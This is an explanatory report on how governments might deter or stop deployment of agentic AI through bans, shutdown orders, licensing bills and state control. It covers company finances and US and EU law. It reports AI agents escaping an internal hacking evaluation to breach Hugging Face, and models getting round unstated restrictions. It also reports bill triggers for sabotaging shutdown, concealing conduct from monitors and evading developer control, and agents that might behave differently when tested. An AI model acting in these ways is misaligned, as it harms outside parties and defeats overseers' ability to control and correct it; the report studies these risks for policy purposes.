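# Government bans and state control as deterrents to deploying agentic AI

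## What governments would restrain, and why companies deploy

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on computers or the world with little human direction. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, sell agents that write software and automate office work. A government that wants to keep the most capable agents out of use can restrict deployment through laws, licences, bans and shutdown orders, or it can reserve the strongest systems for the state. How well either approach would work depends a good deal on how much money companies stand to gain by deploying agents, and by late 2026 the sums had become very large.

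### Agents and the ways of deploying them

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, explain agency with the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, including deciding which papers matter. They treat agency as a matter of degree that increases with four characteristics. Underspecification is the extent to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the extent to which it acts without a human in between. Goal-directedness means that the system behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective, and long-term planning means that its decisions depend on one another over a long period. A factory robot may run unattended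 for weeks and still not count as an agent, because it affects only the product in front of it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith focuses on planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He says a system plans agentically when it uses a model of the world to work out how to reach an objective and then carries out the plan. A program that writes a business plan on request meets this definition only if it draws up the plan in order to carry it out.

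The line between agents and models that only answer prompts is awkward to write into law, because the same model can fall on either side of it. Chan and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a 2023 program that chained together calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 until it had completed a task on the user's computer. OpenAI had released a model that answered prompts, and outsiders made it into an agent. A rule about agents may therefore have to cover the underlying model or the tools that customers connect to it.

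Companies can deploy an AI system in several ways. In external deployment, a company sells access to a system that runs on servers it owns or rents, so it can withdraw the system later. In internal deployment, the company uses the system for its own work. For example, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model.

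A rule written for one of these forms can easily miss the others. A ban on sales doesn't cover internal use, which carries its own risks. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research might advance its models faster than its safety measures. An order to switch off a hosted service does not affect weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

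### What a state can do

The instruments run from light to heavy, and a government can combine them.

- A disclosure duty obliges a company to report information about a system, such as test results or accidents. The company still decides whether to release it.
- Pre-deployment review lets a government body examine a model before release, with or without the power to refuse. The White House runs a voluntary version, described in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, that can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access.
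- Under a licensing regime the company may not deploy until an authority grants permission, and the authority can attach conditions or take the permission back.
- A deployment ban prohibits release or use. It may cover every system above some threshold, certain uses only, or one named product.
- An export control limits transfers of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons.
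- A shutdown order stops a system already in use, as when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.
- Under a state monopoly the government alone owns the most capable systems or decides who may use them.

Most of these work by deterrence, which means making the expected loss from a decision exceed the expected gain. The expected loss from breaking a rule is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, plus any lost contracts and damage to the company's reputation. A company may deploy despite a heavy fine if it expects to escape detection or to earn far more than the fine.

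Unlike deterrence, prevention does not depend on what the company wants. A developer without enough chips cannot train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and a company cannot sell a model if the state holds the only copy of the weights.

A single policy often both prevents and deters. An export control on chips prevents training abroad where buyers have no other source, but only deters smugglers where they do. A shutdown order works by deterrence unless officials control the servers, because the company has to switch the system off itself and does so to avoid worse consequences. Even a state monopoly prevents deployment only of the systems the state holds. To stop a rival who trains a new one, the government still has to threaten penalties or cut off supplies.

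### Why companies deploy agents

Chan and colleagues set out the incentives to deploy agents when agents were still mostly experimental. They give two economic reasons. First, an agent needs less human labour per task, so a company that deploys one can undercut a competitor that does not. Second, an agent may also do the task better, because nobody prescribes its method and it can search a wider range of solutions. Their example is the program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that at first looked like a mistake.

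Fear of rivals gives militaries a reason to deploy agentic AI. If one country's armed forces adopt a system that acts faster than human decision-makers can, others may feel compelled to follow, and to take less care than they otherwise would. Chan and colleagues doubt that governments could easily introduce and maintain a total ban on such systems. They think it may be easier to keep the systems from spreading beyond a few technologically advanced users, which is closer to state control than to prohibition.

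Prestige is the motive least explained by money, so fines do little to weaken it. Researchers win grants and reputation by building agents, companies use them to attract talent, and nations use them to display competence. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who believed that governments would use AI to terrorise people but said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

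They add that agency can emerge without anyone intending it. Larger models learned to reason step by step, which helps with long tasks, although their designers had trained them only to predict text. A company trying to make a better chatbot might end up with a more capable agent.

Companies might hold back of their own accord, because AI systems often fail and a failing agent does more damage than a failing search engine. Chan and colleagues accept that failures are a barrier but judge it weak compared with the hype and investment, citing repeated cases in which organisations deployed faulty systems and harm followed. They base this judgement on past behaviour and did not measure how much risk a company will tolerate for a given profit.

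Carlsmith goes further by explaining how a company could deploy a dangerous system without being reckless. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research or hacking, that plan in the sense given above, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people. He argues that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, and that it will be much harder to build one that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that sometimes would but is still "at least superficially attractive to deploy". The flawed system's benefits are visible immediately, while its flaw may appear only in situations the developer has not tried.

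Carlsmith was far from certain of this, and he listed reasons why an economy might automate without agents. Translating languages or classifying proteins does not seem to require planning. Specialised systems might be cheaper. The risks might push developers towards safer designs. The AI systems of 2021 mostly did not plan, and the most profitable future systems might not either. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, calling such numbers rough and subjective. One can reject these estimates and still accept his point about incentives, which is the part relevant to a ban.

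There is now evidence on one of Carlsmith's doubts, and it suggests that customers do pay for agents. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes Anthropic's growth particularly to Claude Code, an agent that writes software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists a greater focus on agents among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, alongside new models and price cuts. These products may lack the strategic understanding Carlsmith had in mind, so their success does not confirm his whole argument, but it does make it seem unlikely that the market will settle on systems that only answer questions.

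Axios observes that an agent is more valuable to its user when it can read email and use the internet, and AI companies acknowledge that each added permission can increase the risk of unintended actions. A developer can make an agent safer by removing permissions, but doing so makes the agent harder to sell.

### The money at stake

Anthropic's figures are firmer than OpenAI's because the company had to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares in November 2026. Financial Express and Khaleej Times report the main numbers from those filings. OpenAI remains private, and its figures reached the press through unnamed people and investor calls. The Straits Times reports its quarterly revenue. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) gives its operating loss, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in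 Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives its latest run rate. A run rate is an unaudited indicator that scales recent revenue up to a year, so it includes money the company has not yet earned.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Run rate (unaudited) | $81 billion, 31 October | $50 billion, end of November |
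| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion | about $750 billion, for computing |
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The two columns are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Russian report explains. OpenAI also calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, a figure that still circulates. OpenAI told investors that same month that it was about $50 billion, and that number was unchanged two months later.

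Neither company made an operating profit in the quarter, so revenue overstates the gain from deployment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes Anthropic's loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation scheme. Excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charges, the company had an operating margin of 15%. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, a sign of how readily customers can switch to other providers.

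Companies' commitments to buy computing power may matter more for deterrence than their revenue. Anthropic's commitments are about eleven times its run rate, and OpenAI's are fifteen times its own. A company that withdraws a model loses the sales immediately but must keep paying for most of the computing power it has contracted, unless it can resell the capacity or renegotiate. An ordinary fine is small by comparison. A $1 billion fine, for example, would equal four and a half days of sales at Anthropic's October run rate. An order to take every product off the market for a month would cost Anthropic nearly $7 billion in sales, although a ban on a single model would cost less, since many customers would switch to an older one.

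A government that stopped deployment would be acting against the interests of the companies that supply the computing, as well as the developer's. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Together they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, with Amazon the largest at $220 billion. Not all of that is for AI, and much of the AI spending supports products other than agents. Some of these suppliers are also Anthropic's shareholders. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock alongside the public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia, which both sell chips or cloud services to the AI industry, took $10 billion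 each.

Investors have begun to doubt whether the spending will pay off. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that the four large companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results, and that three of them had negative cash flow. These doubts could slow the building of data centres, but they also give companies that already have data centres a reason to sell more, and sooner.

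### Why governments took up the question in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident exposed what Axios calls "aggressive rogue AI swarms". Anthropic has said that capable models in general are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often by getting round restrictions that nobody had thought to spell out.

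Governments had mostly had warnings until the breach gave them an actual case, in which the victim was an outside company. A ban on external deployment alone would not have applied, because the agents were being tested and no customer was using them for the work that led to the attack.

OpenAI responded by rewriting its safety rules and adding monitoring and security safeguards, Axios reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed development over safety concerns, and both resumed once new safeguards were in place. In July the two companies had also backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. Axios likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each does better by going ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same year he took the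 company public. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among others who called for one. Their conduct could be read as hypocrisy, but someone who wanted a common limit and expected to lose by observing it alone would act the same way.

Political pressure also came from other sources. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and Senator Bernie Sanders called on his colleagues to meet about the danger. By November, AI had become a central issue in the American midterm elections. Axios reported that the United States still had no mandatory national framework, partly for fear of giving China an advantage, while Congress considered bills that went as far as a permanent ban on superintelligence.

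## What laws and bills allow governments to stop

European Union law lets officials order a frontier model off the market. The United States has no federal statute written for that purpose, and the Commerce Department relied on export-control law when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that would create such a power, and the White House has set up a voluntary system. Legal texts establish what a government may do, but they are poor evidence of how often officials would use a power or whether companies would obey. The laws and bills differ a good deal in which systems they cover, what must happen before officials can act, who decides, how quickly, and what a company risks by refusing.

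### Laws in force

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans several uses of AI, including manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and social scoring. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of the bans is specific to agents, but the ban on manipulation could cover an agent that tricked people out of their savings.

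The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to act, and officials may first open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's powers apply mainly to external deployment.

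China comes closer to licensing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, who can order a provider to suspend the service. The measures do not apply to companies that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China. Because the assessment and filing requirements depend on a service's influence over opinion, they are less likely to apply to an agent that automates a firm's accounts than to a popular chatbot.

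AI laws in American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can block a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois also passed a frontier-safety bill shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

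### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to build a framework that lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

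Only the government and a few companies can tell which models the order covers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national-security officials is to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals-intelligence service, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

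Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published it.

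Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), a Singapore-based broadcaster, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. These milestones leave the checking to the companies and do not authorise officials to stop a release.

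President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Such a body can coordinate the powers its members already hold, but Congress would have to grant any new power to halt private deployment.

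### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Every developer above that threshold would have to publish transparency reports and disclose critical safety incidents to the government. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", a private inspector with continuing access to their records. *Congress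 moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies fall in this top tier.

Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whereas these duties do not in themselves stop a release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An inspector who concludes that such a risk is imminent would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

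The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without warning the company if time were too short. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order within that time, with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had followed, so a company's model could be suspended for up to 45 days before judicial review.

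Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Prison matters for deterrence because executives would serve the sentence themselves, whereas shareholders could bear a financial penalty.

The order can cover development and internal use as well as sales, and it applies to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. It binds only the developer, its affiliates, and those who knowingly act in concert with them. The bill is therefore weaker against open-weight models, since a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could apparently go on using them.

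Two other clauses would limit the government. One would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. They could no longer use export-control law for that purpose, though they might still use it for others, such as keeping a model from foreign buyers. The other clause would let the Commerce Department raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

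### The Kill Switch Act and other proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely. Companies would then lose one practical excuse for disobeying an order, that a system is too entangled with others to switch off.

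The bill covers only systems that meet two tests. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices. Its operator must offer it to third parties and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. As computing gets cheaper, the first test would exempt steadily larger models unless officials adjusted it, which they could do because the bill requires the department to update both definitions every year. The revenue test is unclear for new products, since a model launched this spring earned nothing last year. Officials would presumably count a company's income from its earlier systems, but the company's lawyers could argue otherwise until a rule settled the matter.

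The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and a loss of control in which the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage also counts. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the harm must already have happened. A company could petition against the order within 48 hours while continuing to obey it. Defying the order would cost up to $20 million a day, about 9% of Anthropic's daily sales at its October run rate. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day.

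Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying them after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

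The bills also differ in what happens when officials miss a deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through under two of them and block them under the third. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may release the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the provisional order lapses and the model can return. Under the Kill Switch Act, if officials don't answer the company's petition within five days, the petition counts as refused and the order stands.

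Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, since it has already had models forced offline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

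The most restrictive proposal in Congress is a permanent ban on superintelligence. It would have to define something that does not yet exist, and a court would need a way to tell whether a developer had built it or was about to. As the table shows, the other laws and bills are based on quantities that an accountant or engineer can check.

| Instrument | Systems covered | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Sanction |
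|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | General-purpose models, with added duties above 10²⁵ operations | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | European Commission | No fixed deadline | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Executive Order 14409, voluntary | Models that meet a classified hacking benchmark | The developer agrees to take part | NSA designates; developer decides on release | Up to 30 days' early access | None |
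| FRONTIER Act, bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations, including internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Immediate for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Systems above $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | An incident that has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | As soon as practicable; petition does not suspend the order | Up to $20 million a day |
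| American AI Security Act, bill | Foundation models that Commerce will specify | Planned release or deployment after major modification | NSA reviews | 30 days, extendable by 30 | No release until the developer follows recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Court-ordered suspension |

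### Would the Kill Switch Act have reached the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill might not have applied to that breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill is aimed at systems offered to third parties, and the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside an internal evaluation.

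The requirement to offer a system to third parties may not exclude unreleased models, because it appears in the definition of a covered company. The definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify as a covered company because it sells other large models, and one could then argue that an unreleased model of sufficient size is also its covered technology. OpenAI could answer that Congress meant the same system to meet both tests, since the revenue must come from "such technology", and a court could accept either reading.

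The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in an environment the developer controls. On that reading, the red-teaming exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and the evaluation could count as that because OpenAI designed it to prompt its models towards advanced exploitation.

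Even if the exclusion did not apply, the department would need an incident of a listed kind. Without ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the incident would have to involve concealment, sabotage of a shutdown or loss of control. Loss of control seems the best fit, because OpenAI had presumably not intended an attack on an outside company, though it had encouraged its agents to hack. The department can issue an order only after an incident, so it could have prevented a repetition but not the original breach.

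The FRONTIER Act would have done somewhat better, because OpenAI would have had to report the breach. The act lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, and its exception for evaluations applies only to models that deceive their developer. An order to suspend internal use would still require finding a real and imminent prospect of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The American AI Security Act would not have helped, because its review begins when a developer prepares to release a model.

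Lieu and Moran could close much of the gap by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays within the test environment. Developers run dangerous tests to find out what a model might do, and dropping the exclusion altogether would give them a reason to run fewer, because every successful test would become a reportable incident.

### Writing agency into law

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cite autonomous, "agentic" systems as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But neither their bill nor the FRONTIER Act sets a threshold for agency. Both identify dangerous systems by computing and money, which are poor indicators of whether a model answers questions or runs unattended for a week.

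*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency directly and capping it. The paper divides agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across different tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a person. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues an aim when its first attempts fail. All three are meant to be separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could have low agency.

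As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To measure a dimension such as goal persistence, researchers would run the model through multi-step scenarios that show more or less of it, record the activations, and train a simple statistical classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the high examples from the low ones. The probe's score serves as the reading. A second probe supplies the direction in which the activations shift as persistence rises. While the model is running, the system replaces the activations at one layer, *h*, with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is that direction and *α* is the strength of the adjustment. It varies *α* until the reading matches a target between −1 and 1. An *α* of size 1 moves the reading by one standard deviation on a reference set of examples.

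Boddy and Joseph compare the result to a volume dial. A regulator could set one maximum for agents that run power stations and another for research assistants. It could also set an overall limit, like an emissions limit, above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. Boddy and Joseph prefer measuring a system's internals to testing its behaviour because a deceptive agent might restrain itself when it detects a test.

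Boddy and Joseph's method is still a hypothesis. They acknowledge that it needs validation across domains and types of agent, and they offer the three dimensions as a starting point. In the experiment they build on, researchers adjusted how a chatbot represented its user's age, gender, education and social status, which is much simpler than adjusting how an agent behaves over a long task. Boddy and Joseph expect the scale to mean the same thing across models, but legislators would need proof of that before using it to set a legal limit. Otherwise a cautious assistant from one developer and a reckless one from another might both score 0.6. Legislators would also have to decide how to combine the dimensions, since an agent in critical infrastructure might need high persistence and low independence.

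Enforcement would also be difficult. Customers can make a model more independent after its release, as AutoGPT's makers did with GPT-4, so an earlier probe reading may no longer hold. Anyone with an open model's weights can remove the adjustment. A developer under commercial pressure might train a model to give a low probe reading without changing its behaviour.

Legislators could instead define an agent by its permissions, such as whether it may spend money, run code or contact outsiders without a person's approval. Inspectors could check permissions far more easily than activations. But a company could satisfy such a rule by having an employee approve every action without reading it.

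### Incumbents and discretion

Regulation can protect large companies by burdening their smaller competitors, because a fixed cost such as an audit is harder for a new company to bear than for one with billions in revenue. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry criticised an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act for its "aggressive auditing regime". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, replied that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports his view that smaller innovators could get on with their work. The bill's tiers mostly support his view. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model has no obligations under the bill unless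 it does enough training to become a frontier developer itself, and the largest companies face the costliest inspections.

The objection is stronger against the unpublished August framework. Large companies saw it in advance and could prepare their models and paperwork, while smaller developers had to guess what reviewers would look for. Established companies can also shape rules before they pass, as Anthropic's draft shows, though that alone does not make the rules bad.

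A related complaint is that officials judge by secret criteria. The Federation of American Scientists objects that when the NSA both writes and applies the standard, no outside expert can catch its mistakes. A defender of secrecy could reply that developers would train around a published hacking benchmark and attackers would learn from it what the models can do. The Federation suggests a compromise that addresses much of this concern. Federally funded research centres, which already have security clearances and take no money from AI developers, would check the classified evaluations, while a civilian agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

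The FRONTIER Act limits officials' discretion better than the executive order does. Each order under the Act must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The Secretary must send Congress a copy within three days and bears the burden of proof at the hearing. Officials have the most freedom during the provisional period, when they can act on a preliminary judgement with hardly any judicial review. Acting quickly may require that freedom, but an administration with a grudge against a company could use those weeks to do it serious commercial harm.

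### Federal and state power

The dispute over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws, has delayed federal legislation more than any other. An earlier House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state AI rules for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that its wording could displace the state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act dropped the general freeze but, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

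Technology companies want a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate on 1 December that states might each define AI products differently and that this would hurt smaller firms most. His association estimates that preempting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

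Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He said of a proposed three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to survive at least until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. This is a modest request, and if state laws ended sooner, companies could spend months under neither set of rules.

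The White House had already opposed Fiefia's own bill, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February it called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the majority leader of Utah's Senate. The bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has also tried to override state laws through an executive order and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

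On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. By the start of December, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. His support may matter even though his party lost the midterms. The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is enough to pass a bill in the House but 31 and 11 votes short of overriding a presidential veto, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

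Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress convenes. At the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If both chambers have not approved it by 3 January, he will have to reintroduce it, this time as a member of the House majority's leadership.

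## What formal models say about penalties and races

Economists usually analyse penalties with a model from the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a law when doing so promises more than the best lawful use of their time and money. A company with a forbidden product would then deploy it when

*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is the extra profit the company expects from deploying now rather than obeying, *p* is the probability that the government penalises it, and *F* is the monetary penalty. If deploying now would earn an extra $300 million in profit and the company sees a 10% chance of a $2 billion fine, the expected penalty is $200 million, so the company deploys.

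In this simple version, a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. In Becker's full version, the expected value of the offence to the offender is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the money value of the punishment and *U* is how much the offender values a given income. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a 10% rise in the punishment than to a 10% rise in the chance of conviction, and offenders who like risk do the opposite. A start-up that will fail without its next product has little to lose from a bigger fine, so it probably behaves like an offender who likes risk.

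Catching offenders costs money, but raising the statutory fine costs almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. This policy stops working once the fine exceeds what a company owns, because no court can collect more.

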